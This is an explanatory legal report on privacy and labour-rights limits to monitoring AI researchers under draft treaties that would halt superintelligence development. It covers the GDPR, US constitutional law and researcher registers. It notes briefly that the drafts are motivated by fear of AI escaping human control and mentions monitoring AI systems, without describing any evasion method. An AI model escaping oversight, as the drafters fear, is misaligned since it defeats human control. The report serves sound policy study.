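# Privacy and labor-rights limits on monitoring AI researchers in democracies

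## What monitoring AI researchers would involve and which rights it affects

Monitoring AI researchers means recording who does advanced AI research, where they work and what they work on, so that governments can check whether anyone is breaking an international agreement to limit such research. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted one, mostly because they fear that AI systems much more capable than people would escape human control. The drafts rely mainly on tracking the specialised chips that AI needs, but some would also have officials interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in their offices. Most of these researchers work for private companies in democracies and have legal rights that this monitoring could affect.

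The case for monitoring researchers starts from a gap in chip controls. AI improves through more computing power, more data and better algorithms, so an agreement that froze only computing power would let the other two keep improving. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Scher knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster that small. Ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a serious project would eventually need hardware that inspectors can see, but until then inspectors would have to look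 for the researchers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four include interviews or human intelligence and two include monitoring researchers' employment. It assesses only technical feasibility and expressly excludes legal frictions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the US government may legally restrict the release of AI models or classify AI research as secret. Mark and Scher think a classification scheme would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional. What officials may do to researchers to check compliance with a ban is a separate legal question, because the checks could be unlawful even if the courts upheld the ban.

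### What the drafts propose

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters call it illustrative and admit that they are not well versed in international law. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to check whether countries keep the agreement. A 15-seat Executive Council would oversee the agency, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, including China and Russia.

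Under the personnel measures in *Article IX*, each country would set up a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers, tell them what the treaty forbids and punish violations. The ISIA could interview researchers, monitor their "employment status and whereabouts", and keep its own auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. It could also add other measures, because the list is open-ended. The article's only privacy safeguard is that the ISIA would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible when it reports what it learned to the Executive Council.

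Interviews and tracking would apply to anyone who has worked on restricted research, meaning the AI research the agreement would prohibit, and to anyone now working in an "adjacent" area. Article VIII of the same draft defines restricted research broadly, to include any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient, training methods that run on consumer hardware, advances in making AI chips, and research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Nearly all of this is lawful today, so most of the former researchers covered would be monitored only because of a lawful job they once held. Article IX does not define "adjacent" or specify whether "whereabouts" means a country of residence or a phone's location. It also sets no date for a person's monitoring to end.

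*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a revised version published within months, keeps the monitoring of researchers' employment but drops the monitoring of their whereabouts. The United States and China would conduct the interviews, which the researcher's home state could oversee, and would also supply the auditors. This is a mixed improvement for a researcher in Paris, because nobody would track her travel but a Chinese official might question her. The revision repeats the promise of confidentiality, but its next article requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered.

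Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for employment monitoring. The precedent is weak because those scientists applied for the center's money, whereas Article IX would cover people who had not applied for anything.

In the broader 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban. Roughly half apply to people or their daily work, while others apply to chips, code and AI models. The table lists the personnel measures that raise the hardest legal questions, along with the two kinds of tracking in Article IX.

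| Measure | What it would mean for a researcher | Rights mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Inspectors ask whether she has done restricted research since the ban | Protection against self-incrimination |
| Polygraphs | Examiners add a lie-detector test to those conversations | Privacy, self-incrimination |
| Intelligence gathering | Agencies read her messages and look for chip rentals or hiring | Privacy against the state |
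| International search warrants | Inspectors search her property, files and computers | Privacy against the state |
| Monitoring software | Outside inspectors oversee a log of what she does on work devices | Personal data, privacy at work |
| Controlled workplaces | She works in a secured room without her phone | Privacy at work |
| Review before publication | The verification body reads her results before anyone else may | Free expression |
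| Employment tracking | Officials record each change of job | Personal data |
| Whereabouts tracking | Officials record where she is | Personal data, freedom of movement |

Several of these mechanisms resemble existing practices. Companies already log activity on work laptops, and Scher notes that external inspectors would be the new element. Interviews have a precedent in the chemical weapons treaty. Scher ranks the mechanisms in each group by priority, with the most intrusive near the bottom. Polygraphs and sting operations come last for secret projects, and controlled workplaces come last of the twelve for declared organisations. The ranking already counts privacy against a mechanism, so it doesn't independently prove that these measures would work badly, but it does suggest that a drafter could leave them out and lose little.

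Scher also warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments or others could use such mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Whistleblower channels carry little of that risk, but other mechanisms on the list would need extremely careful implementation. The paper leaves the design of the safeguards to future work.

### How many people, and for how long

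The number of people covered depends on which groups a drafter includes. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six leading models, then raised the figure to about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies to allow for firms that publish no names. They think only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. From these figures, Scher and colleagues consider tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

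Scher guesses that most of the monitored researchers would pose no threat. Criminalizing the research might reduce the total effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though Scher calls this figure speculative. If it is roughly right, most of the monitoring would be of people who had already stopped doing the research.

Personnel checks may also miss cheating. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a government could keep people who know about the cheating away from inspectors, or staff the project with loyalists. They consider interviews useful when little is at stake but weak when the stakes are high. They also say extreme limits on personal liberty would be politically difficult in liberal countries, and they would rather focus on monitoring hardware.

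Others rate these methods higher. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) singles out whistleblower programs and interviews among the human sources that build confidence in an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six layers of verification, and values them partly because they need no new technology and could start at short notice. Such methods rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

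The disagreement is narrower than it looks because Harack and colleagues are describing a state that coaches its own witnesses. A company is easier to monitor in a democracy whose government wants the agreement to work, since nobody in authority is helping it to lie. But a rival power worries most about a secret government project, and monitoring the staff of private companies does little to address that worry.

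Personnel checks will also become less effective as AI automates research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Once AI systems can do the research, a violator needs only chips, and copies of a system are easy to make and much harder to find than a human expert. Baker and colleagues agree that automation would weaken these methods, though people might still manage the work and build data centres. However, Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people.

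### The rights involved

People have a legal right to privacy against the state. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom and every EU member state, protects private life, home and correspondence. Privacy from an employer depends mostly on duties that legislation places on companies. EU and UK data protection law imposes heavy duties on nearly all employers. The United States has no general federal equivalent, although the California Consumer Privacy Act covers the employees of larger businesses.

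Those European duties apply to personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes public information, such as a job title on a web page. It also includes a door log that uses staff numbers instead of names, if someone can work out who the staff are.

European courts judge an interference with a right by whether it is proportionate. It must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim and do no more harm than good. Whether monitoring researchers passes this test depends partly on the engineering dispute above. Tracking people is hard to call necessary if monitoring chips would catch the same violations, but it is easier to justify if half of the important ideas need only a handful of chips. The number of people tracked also matters, because a register of 5,000 specialists is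 much easier to defend than one of a million chip-company employees. A measure that passes today could fail later, once AI systems do the research. US courts have no single test of this kind. They ask whether a search is reasonable, or how strong the government's reason is for burdening a particular right.

Most US constitutional rights restrict only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A company that reads its engineers' work email on its own initiative does not violate the Fourth Amendment, though it may break other laws. The amendment can apply, however, when the government is involved in a company's monitoring. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways under federal regulations as government searches, but upheld them as reasonable. A treaty that assigned the monitoring to employers would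 therefore not necessarily avoid constitutional limits.

Freedom of movement includes the right to leave any country, including one's own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects this right, subject to limits such as national security. EU citizens may also live and work in other member states. Having to report a trip restricts this freedom slightly. Having to get permission restricts it much more, as does being refused exit on national-security grounds, which China's exit law allows.

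The protection against self-incrimination bars the state from forcing people to supply evidence for their own conviction. In the United States it comes from the Fifth Amendment, and the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of the right to a fair trial. Interviews used to enforce a research ban are likely to conflict with this protection, because their purpose is to learn whether the researcher broke the ban. Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison, so a researcher who answers truthfully could be confessing to a crime.

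### Cleared employees and private ones

The US National Security Agency requires all its personnel to take polygraph tests. A private AI company in the US that required an engineer to take the same test would usually break the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, a federal law that exempts government employers.

A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. Someone who wants one applies for it, signs forms that open her records to investigators, and accepts continuous vetting, meaning automated checks of those records for as long as she holds the clearance. The secrets belong to the government, and the Supreme Court said in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance. If she refuses the vetting, she loses access to the secrets and probably the job, but she can work somewhere else. Courts also give the government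 more freedom to manage its own workforce than to regulate the public.

A private researcher covered by Article IX has not applied for a government post, holds no state secrets and draws no state salary. Since the agreement would cover her whole field, refusing to be monitored could mean giving up her profession. Consent can therefore do very little to justify monitoring her legally, although it does much to justify monitoring people who apply for sensitive government posts. European law makes a similar distinction. Governments there have wide latitude to screen people for sensitive posts, and the GDPR does not cover states' own national security activities, but a government's interest in a private company's staff records does not by itself exempt the company from the regulation.

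Many people with clearances work for private contractors, and the strict rules apply to them through the clearance and the contract. Someone drafting a monitoring law might therefore be tempted to require a clearance for all frontier AI work, which would put private researchers under those rules by law instead of by choice.

### An invented lab

A hypothetical AI lab has 1,000 research staff, with 600 in San Francisco, 250 in Paris and 150 in London. Of these, 400 are foreign nationals in the country where they work. The lab would employ about a fifth of the 5,000 people that Scher and colleagues estimate for the top companies. Its staff share an employer and a codebase and do the same kind of research in all three cities, but a monitoring rule would be subject to the US Constitution and Californian law in San Francisco, the GDPR and French labour law in Paris, and the United Kingdom's own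 data protection and human rights acts in London.

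## Choosing a legal basis for monitoring

Suppose the lab's head office tells its offices in all three cities to log what researchers do on their work computers. It also wants to send a personnel declaration, a list of named researchers with facts about their work, to the verification body that checks countries' compliance with the agreement. The lab could base this on each researcher's consent, its contractual authority as an employer, or a statute. In San Francisco, it could do much of this on its own authority, because US law generally lets private employers monitor staff unless a particular rule forbids it. In Paris and London, by contrast, it may not use anyone's personal data without a lawful basis, which must be one of a short list of grounds in data protection law.

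### Consent and contract under the GDPR

Article 6 of the GDPR sets out six lawful bases for using personal data, which the UK kept when it left the EU. A company may use personal data with the person's consent, or when it needs the data to perform a contract with that person, to obey a legal obligation, to protect someone's life, to carry out a public task, or to pursue a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not outweigh. The regulation's preamble generally reserves the protection of life for cases where no other basis is available, and its examples are epidemics and disasters. A company may therefore be unable to rely on that basis even under an agreement meant to prevent human extinction.

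Consent is rarely a valid legal basis for monitoring employees. The GDPR accepts consent only if the person gives it freely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines that this is unlikely at work, because employees may fear what happens if they refuse. In 2019 the Greek regulator fined a PwC company €150,000, partly because it had told employees it was relying on their consent when it was relying on other grounds. Officials who asked researchers for consent directly would have much the same problem, since the GDPR's preamble says that people are unlikely to be able to refuse a public authority freely.

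Even freely given consent would be a poor legal basis, because Article 7 lets people withdraw it at any time. A researcher who decided to start restricted research could withdraw first, and the verification body could then no longer monitor the person it most needed to watch. Consent is more useful where refusing has no adverse consequences. German law, for example, recognises that an employee may consent freely if she benefits or shares her employer's aim. That could cover a voluntary interview programme in which managers never learn who declined. Japan's clearance law also relies on consent, but for people who would handle government secrets.

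The lab's contracts with its researchers are also a weak legal basis. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a use of data is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. The lab can pay an engineer and assign her work without reporting her project history to inspectors, so the reporting is not indispensable, even if her contract requires it.

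European employers usually rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for security monitoring. An AI lab has an interest in preventing the theft of its models. It can log access to them if no less intrusive measure would protect them and the harm to staff is not excessive. The logging must also respect the limits on workplace monitoring that the European Court of Human Rights set in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017).

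Sending those logs to a verification body is harder to justify. In the *Meta* case, the Court said that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to fight crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. An AI lab could argue that proving its own compliance is part of its business, since a violation might shut it down. That argument seems reasonable for sharing a list of the managers responsible for compliance, but it is weaker for sharing the job histories of 250 people in Paris whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

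### National employment rules and works agreements

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states adopt more specific rules for employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. The rules must include concrete safeguards for dignity and fundamental rights, particularly where employers monitor the workplace or share data within a corporate group. Two German cases leave little room to use Article 88 to relax the GDPR for AI labs.

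The first case began during the pandemic, when the state of Hesse streamed school lessons without asking its teachers to consent. Hesse relied on a state law that allowed employers to use staff data when the employment relationship required it. In case C-34/21 (2023), the Court of Justice held that a provision that only repeats the GDPR's general conditions is not a "more specific rule" under Article 88. National courts must disregard such a provision unless it qualifies as an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. A law that merely let labs monitor researchers "where necessary for AI safety" would probably fail the Article 88 test for the same reason.

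In the other case, a company testing the personnel software Workday had agreed with its works council, an elected body of employees with legal rights over workplace measures, on which staff data it could send to its American parent. It sent more than agreed, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers, and an employee sued. German labour courts had largely allowed companies and works councils some flexibility in such agreements, according to *European Court of Justice*, a note on the case by the law firm CMS. The Court of Justice of the European Union ended that in *MK v K GmbH* (2024), case C-65/23. A works agreement must satisfy the GDPR's general principles and its rules on lawful bases and sensitive data, and courts may review the whole agreement, as LexBlog explains.

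Germany's Federal Labour Court decided the dispute in May 2025. It found the extra transfer unnecessary under the legitimate-interest ground and treated the employee's loss of control over the data as damage, according to a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union. He received €200, a trivial sum for one person, but a company that unlawfully shared data on thousands of researchers could face thousands of such claims. The ruling also means that a union or works council cannot approve otherwise unlawful monitoring on its members' behalf, though its agreement can still help the company show that the measure is proportionate.

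### What a European statute would need

Compulsory reporting to a verification body therefore needs a legal obligation or a public task as its legal basis. Under Article 6(3), either must come from EU law or the law of a member state, and that law must serve a public aim and be proportionate to it. An act of Congress does not create such an obligation for the Paris office, even if the parent company could face heavy penalties for ignoring it. A treaty that France had ratified might count, because ratified treaties rank above statutes in French law. But people must be able to foresee how a law will affect them, and the undefined, open-ended tracking of whereabouts in Article IX of the draft treaty would probably fail that test.

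Some data in a researcher's file needs further legal justification. Article 9 bars the use of data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, union membership, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. The Court of Justice interprets this broadly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian anti-corruption declarations, it held that even a spouse's name is sensitive data if a reader could infer someone's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, an interviewer's note that a researcher belongs to a group campaigning against AI treaties would reveal a political opinion. Explicit consent is one exception, but employees can rarely give it freely. A monitoring regime would more likely need a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains specific safeguards.

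Article 10 of the GDPR allows the use of data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it. If countries made restricted research a crime, a company's internal list of suspected violators could count as criminal-offence data. UK law expressly includes allegations in this category.

A statute can also restrict researchers' rights, such as the right to see their own file or learn who has received it. Article 23 allows this for purposes that include national security and crime prevention. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and the law must specify details such as the kinds of data, the safeguards and the storage period. Such a law could let an agency delay telling a researcher that she was under investigation, but the agency and her employer would still need a lawful basis for processing her data.

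The GDPR's exclusion for national security gives governments only a limited way around these requirements. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when a British law let ministers order telecoms companies to hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies, because the companies were processing the data. In a companion case, *La Quadrature du Net*, the court said the GDPR also covers private parties that process data for security purposes. An intelligence service that collected the same data itself, without imposing duties on a company, would be outside EU data protection law but still subject to the European Convention on Human Rights.

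Even a state body cannot rely on the exclusion just because its work touches on security. In 2024 the Court applied the GDPR to an Austrian parliamentary committee that was investigating a counterterrorism agency and had published a witness's name. A national office that kept a personnel register would have to show that keeping the register was itself a national security activity. It could perhaps argue this for a list of people suspected of secretly building dangerous systems, but much less plausibly for a routine list of everyone who works at a lab.

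### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The UK has made it easier for companies to give data to officials. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interests", in force since February 2026. It covers private companies using data to safeguard national security, to detect crime, or to answer a request from a body that needs the data for a public task. A company relying on it must show that the use is necessary but no longer has to weigh that need against the rights of the person concerned. A company's London office could therefore hand over records on grounds that would be doubtful for its Paris office.

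The same act allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to designate ratified treaties as a legal basis for public tasks. The list began with a UK–US agreement on access to electronic evidence. Ministers could add an AI treaty by regulation, without a new act of Parliament. Private companies can also use the UK's national security exemption, but they still need a lawful basis.

EU reform has been less helpful to a drafter. The GDPR amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would narrow the definition of personal data and make such data easier to use in training AI, but they would leave Article 88 and the requirement of freely given consent unchanged.

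### Government pressure on US employers

In San Francisco, the lab can usually make monitoring a condition of the job and dismiss anyone who refuses, subject to specific laws such as the federal limits on polygraphs. Consent and contractual authority can therefore justify far more monitoring in the United States than in Europe, as long as the government is not involved in it.

Courts decide whether an employer's search is state action by asking whether officials coerced or significantly encouraged it; mere approval is not enough. In *Skinner*, the railway drug-testing case, federal regulations required railways to run some tests and only permitted them to run others. The Supreme Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the regulations overrode state laws and union contracts that might have blocked the tests, gave the government a right to the results, and left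 workers unable to refuse. A rule that "permitted" AI companies to search researchers' files for a verification body could easily have the same features.

Officials can also create state action without issuing a regulation. Federal prosecutors investigating tax shelters at the accounting firm KPMG pressed the firm to stop paying its employees' legal fees while it feared an indictment that could have destroyed it. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), a federal appeals court attributed the firm's decision to the government and upheld the dismissal of charges against 13 defendants. An AI company that depended on the government for licences or contracts might comply with official requests just as readily.

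The law on child sexual abuse images suggests a safer design. Online services must report any such images they find, but the statute does not require them to search. Appeals courts have generally treated the companies' own scanning as a private search rather than a government one. A monitoring law on this model would require a lab to report any restricted research it discovered, without requiring it to search anyone's files. The drawback is that a lab could avoid reporting violations by not looking for them.

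State action does not by itself make monitoring unlawful, since a court may still find the search reasonable, as in *Skinner*.

### California's additional protections

California gives the San Francisco staff some rights against their employer. Since 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has let employees of covered companies see, correct and, with many exceptions, delete the data their employer holds about them. They can also limit some uses of sensitive data, which includes precise location. The company must tell them what it collects and keep its use reasonably necessary and proportionate. Regulations in force since January 2026 also require a written risk assessment before a company uses automated processing to infer, for example, an employee's performance or reliability from systematic observation.

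These rights are weaker than the GDPR's. The company does not need a lawful basis before it starts monitoring, and the act does not stop it from obeying other laws or answering a subpoena. The state constitution may matter more. Its right to privacy binds private organisations as well as government, so a researcher could use it to challenge intrusive monitoring by a company. The California Supreme Court held that the right applies to private organisations in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), although it upheld the drug tests that college athletes had challenged. Congress could override these state protections by statute.

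### Why a treaty cannot fill the gaps

A US treaty can support legislation that Congress might otherwise lack the power to pass, but it cannot remove constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that military courts had violated the Constitution by trying two American women without juries. The women were accused of killing their husbands, servicemen stationed in England and Japan, and the government relied partly on agreements with those countries to justify the trials. Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. Only four justices joined that opinion, but the Court repeated the principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988), when it struck down a ban on hostile signs outside embassies.

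An AI treaty could not authorise inspectors to search a researcher's home on terms that the Fourth Amendment forbids. It also might not bind private companies, since many treaties have no domestic force in the United States until Congress passes a law to implement them. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses the conflict with constitutional limits by requiring states to give as much access as they can for inspections at short notice, while taking account of their constitutional rules on searches and seizures. The US implementing law provides for warrants when an owner refuses entry. An AI agreement without a similar clause could force the United States to break either the treaty or its own Constitution.

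European courts take a similar view. In 2017 the Court of Justice found that the EU could not conclude a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, because parts of it were incompatible with fundamental rights. UK domestic law is the exception because courts there cannot strike down an act of Parliament. A clearly worded statute could therefore authorise monitoring that breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, though researchers could still take the UK to the European Court of Human Rights.

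### What current US instruments would supply

The United States has no statute that requires companies to monitor researchers for a verification body. Its closest equivalent to a national framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The commitments concern models rather than staff. A company that decided to monitor researchers as part of its controls would be using its ordinary authority as an employer, and its Paris office could not cite the accord as a legal obligation.

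Making the agreement voluntary would not settle the state-action question either. If officials asked the signatories to search staff accounts and share the results, researchers could cite *Skinner* and *Stein* to argue that the searches were state action. But they might struggle to prove what officials had asked for if the requests were confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models because that process was confidential. Such secrecy would be a more basic defect in Europe, where an interference with private life must be based on law that people can read.

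The SAFE AI Act would be a firmer legal basis. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a discussion draft in December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The commerce secretary could block a dangerous model, although most measures would take effect only after 18 months. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that violations would bring civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger protections.

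Evaluators employed by the government are state actors, so the Fourth Amendment would apply if they searched a researcher's files, with no need to prove government encouragement or pressure. Their authority to test models would not allow them to compile records on the people who build them. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's AI centre set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". An aggressive official might argue that researchers are an input, but the word most naturally means things like chips and data. Courts would probably want clearer language from Congress before accepting that this power extends to tracking private citizens.

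Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers, according to Hashim and colleagues. Constitutional limits might still apply to these organisations. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court held that a private nonprofit that receives reports of child abuse images was a government entity or agent, largely because of the duties and powers Congress had given it.

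Any statute that did cover researchers would also have to specify who may see their data. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is supposed to be independent, were informally reporting to a White House office. Informal reporting about model tests already raises concerns about the centre's independence. If it extended to personnel files, political officials could see the names and interview records of people who may have criticised them.

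### Which measures each foundation can carry

| Measure | Researcher's consent | Employer's authority | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging work on company systems | Rarely valid in the EU and UK, usually valid in the US | Yes, for the company's own security | Yes, if proportionate (EU, UK) or reasonable (US) |
| Sending a personnel declaration to a verification body | Rarely valid in the EU and UK, usually valid in the US | Doubtful in the EU, easier in the UK since 2026, generally allowed in the US | Yes, if it specifies the data and who receives it |
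| Checking criminal records | Not enough by itself in the EU and UK | Only as far as other laws allow | Yes, with safeguards |
| Interviews | Yes, if refusing costs nothing | Current staff only, about their work | Can require attendance, but not self-incriminating answers |
| Tracking later jobs | Only until she withdraws it | Very little once she has left | Yes, if narrow and limited in time |
| Tracking whereabouts | Only until she withdraws it | Work devices and work trips at most | Reports of trips perhaps, constant location tracking very doubtful |
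| Searching homes and personal devices | Only a search she freely agrees to | No | Usually only with a judge's warrant |

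## Drawing up a register of researchers and sharing it with foreign inspectors

A statute could require the lab to send a personnel declaration to the verification body. In Europe, whether courts upheld that statute would depend on who goes on the register, what each entry records, who holds the register, who may consult it and when entries expire.

The nearest precedent is an agreement between the EU and Canada on airline passenger data, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) blocked. Under the text signed in 2014, airlines would have sent Canada the booking records of everyone flying between the two, so that officials could look for terrorists and serious criminals. The European Parliament referred the agreement to the court before it took effect. *Opinion 1/15 of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2017) accepted the aim, and even the transfer of every passenger's data, but found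 several provisions too vague or broader than strictly necessary. The court had never before tested a draft international agreement against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to its *Press Release No 84/17* (2017).

An AI agreement that the EU itself signed could face the same review. If France signed alone, a researcher would have to start in a French court, which could refer the question to the CJEU.

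### Who goes on the register

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation may collect personal data only for a specific, stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The purpose therefore limits who can be on the register, unless it is as loose as "AI safety". If the purpose is to check that declared labs have stopped restricted research, the register can include people who design training methods or can launch large experiments, but probably not the labs' recruiters or lawyers.

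Scher thinks an agreement would probably require high-risk individuals, as well as organisations, to declare themselves. Individuals would need a clear test of whether they count as high-risk, such as control over a stated amount of computing power, because otherwise they could break the law unknowingly. For the chip industry, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies as a cheaper alternative to monitoring engineers. This would also keep up to a million people off the register.

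The verification argument for a longer list is that a violator will recruit people who aren't on it. The passenger ruling partly supports this argument. The CJEU allowed Canada to receive data on passengers nobody suspected, because exempting some groups would have helped dangerous passengers avoid the check, and because everyone entering Canada goes through border control. A government could argue that everyone doing technical work at a frontier lab is similarly subject to inspection.

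Keeping former researchers on the register is harder to justify. The court saw no connection, even an indirect one, between the fight against crime and the data of passengers who had left Canada without raising suspicion. Keeping people on a register because they once did restricted research looks much like keeping those passengers' data. A government could fairly reply that former researchers still know how to train a frontier model. But that argument is stronger for the few hundred people who led the work than for everyone who contributed, and it weakens as their knowledge goes out of date.

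### What each entry records

Data minimisation, another GDPR principle, limits an entry to what the purpose requires. An inspector can use a researcher's name, employer, site, role and start date to know whom to expect in a building and whether anyone has moved. A home address and salary add almost nothing.

More detail in the register could help inspectors find secret projects, which sometimes show up as gaps in people's careers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that the United States was probably working on a bomb. An inspector who knew each researcher's specialism and past colleagues might notice that six experts in one technique had left different companies in the same month. But she could find much of this information in published papers and ask for more about those six people once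 she had a reason to.

The passenger agreement listed 19 kinds of data, and the CJEU found three of them too vague. One ended in "etc.", another covered "all available contact information", and the third was a free-text field for general remarks. Canada had promised to delete anything not on the list, but this did not help because the list itself had no clear limits. The court also ruled out sending sensitive data, such as religion or union membership, because fighting terrorism and crime did not justify it. A treaty register would therefore need a closed list of fields and no comments box.

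Automated risk scores would need limits too. Canada planned to run passenger data through computer models, which the court said had a significant margin of error. The court required specific, reliable and non-discriminatory criteria, and a human check before officials acted against anyone. By the European Commission's figures, the system had helped Canada arrest 178 people among 28 million passengers in a year, or about one in 157,000. The court accepted this as evidence that the transfers served their purpose. A researcher register would probably meet that requirement easily, and the dispute would be over whether it collected more data than it needed.

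### Who holds the register

A single international register would be the most useful for verification because no government could secretly edit its own entries, and inspectors could keep track of a researcher who moved from Paris to Toronto. But one breach could expose the whole register, and the GDPR requires security that matches the risk.

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) discovered that hackers had stolen federal staff records and files from its background investigations for security clearances. ISOO (2015), a notice from the government's Information Security Oversight Office, reports that they took personnel data on 4.2 million people and investigation records on 21.5 million, with some people in both groups, for a total of 22.1 million. The investigation records covered health, finances, criminal history and personal acquaintances, and some included investigators'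 interview findings. About 1.8 million of the victims had never applied for an investigation and were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. OPM (2015) later raised its count of people whose fingerprints the hackers had taken from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

The theft also exposed people who were not in the files. The stolen data included State Department employees, so the hackers could identify intelligence officers by looking for embassy staff missing from the data, CNN (2015) reported. The CIA reportedly withdrew officers from Beijing. US officials blamed hackers linked to the Chinese government, which denied involvement, according to The Record. FedScoop's *Office of Personnel Management hack $63M settlement approved by federal judge* dates the earliest known intrusion to November 2013. Claimants in the $63 million settlement were due at least $700 each.

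A register of 5,000 AI researchers would hold far less than OPM did, provided that it stayed separate from interview records. It would still show a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit or threaten, and whose accounts to hack to steal a model. Anyone comparing successive versions could also see who had left the field, perhaps for classified government work. Under a treaty, rival states might receive those versions without having to steal them. Governments therefore have security reasons, besides their researchers' privacy, to limit what the register records.

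US constitutional law allows central registers more readily. In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a New York database of people who had received certain prescription drugs, noting that the state kept the records locked up, destroyed them after five years and made disclosure a crime. But in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's demand that charities report their major donors. California collected the forms from some 60,000 charities, rarely used them to start investigations, and had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 online. The ruling rested on freedom of association, which may not protect an ordinary employment record. Researchers could still cite the ruling against a register of their collaborators or memberships.

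If a US federal agency held the register, the Privacy Act of 1974 would limit its contents to relevant and necessary information and would generally forbid records of how people use their First Amendment rights. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not cover everyone in the San Francisco office.

### Who may consult it, and for how long

Inspectors would prefer to search the register freely, because a request to French officials could warn the person under investigation. The CJEU allowed routine border checks without separate approval, but for later uses it required objective evidence and advance approval from a court or an independent body, except in urgent cases. By analogy, an inspector visiting the Paris office could compare the staff list with the people at their desks, but would need approval to look into one researcher's career.

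The court also objected to the vagueness of a clause that let Canada use the data for "oversight or accountability of the public administration". Another clause allowed disclosure to private individuals without saying who could receive the data or why. A register law would need to specify who may use the register and for what purposes. It would also have to require the authorities to notify researchers individually of special searches and disclosures once this could no longer harm an investigation. An independent authority would have to supervise the system. The passenger agreement failed here because it allowed supervision by an office that took instructions from a superior.

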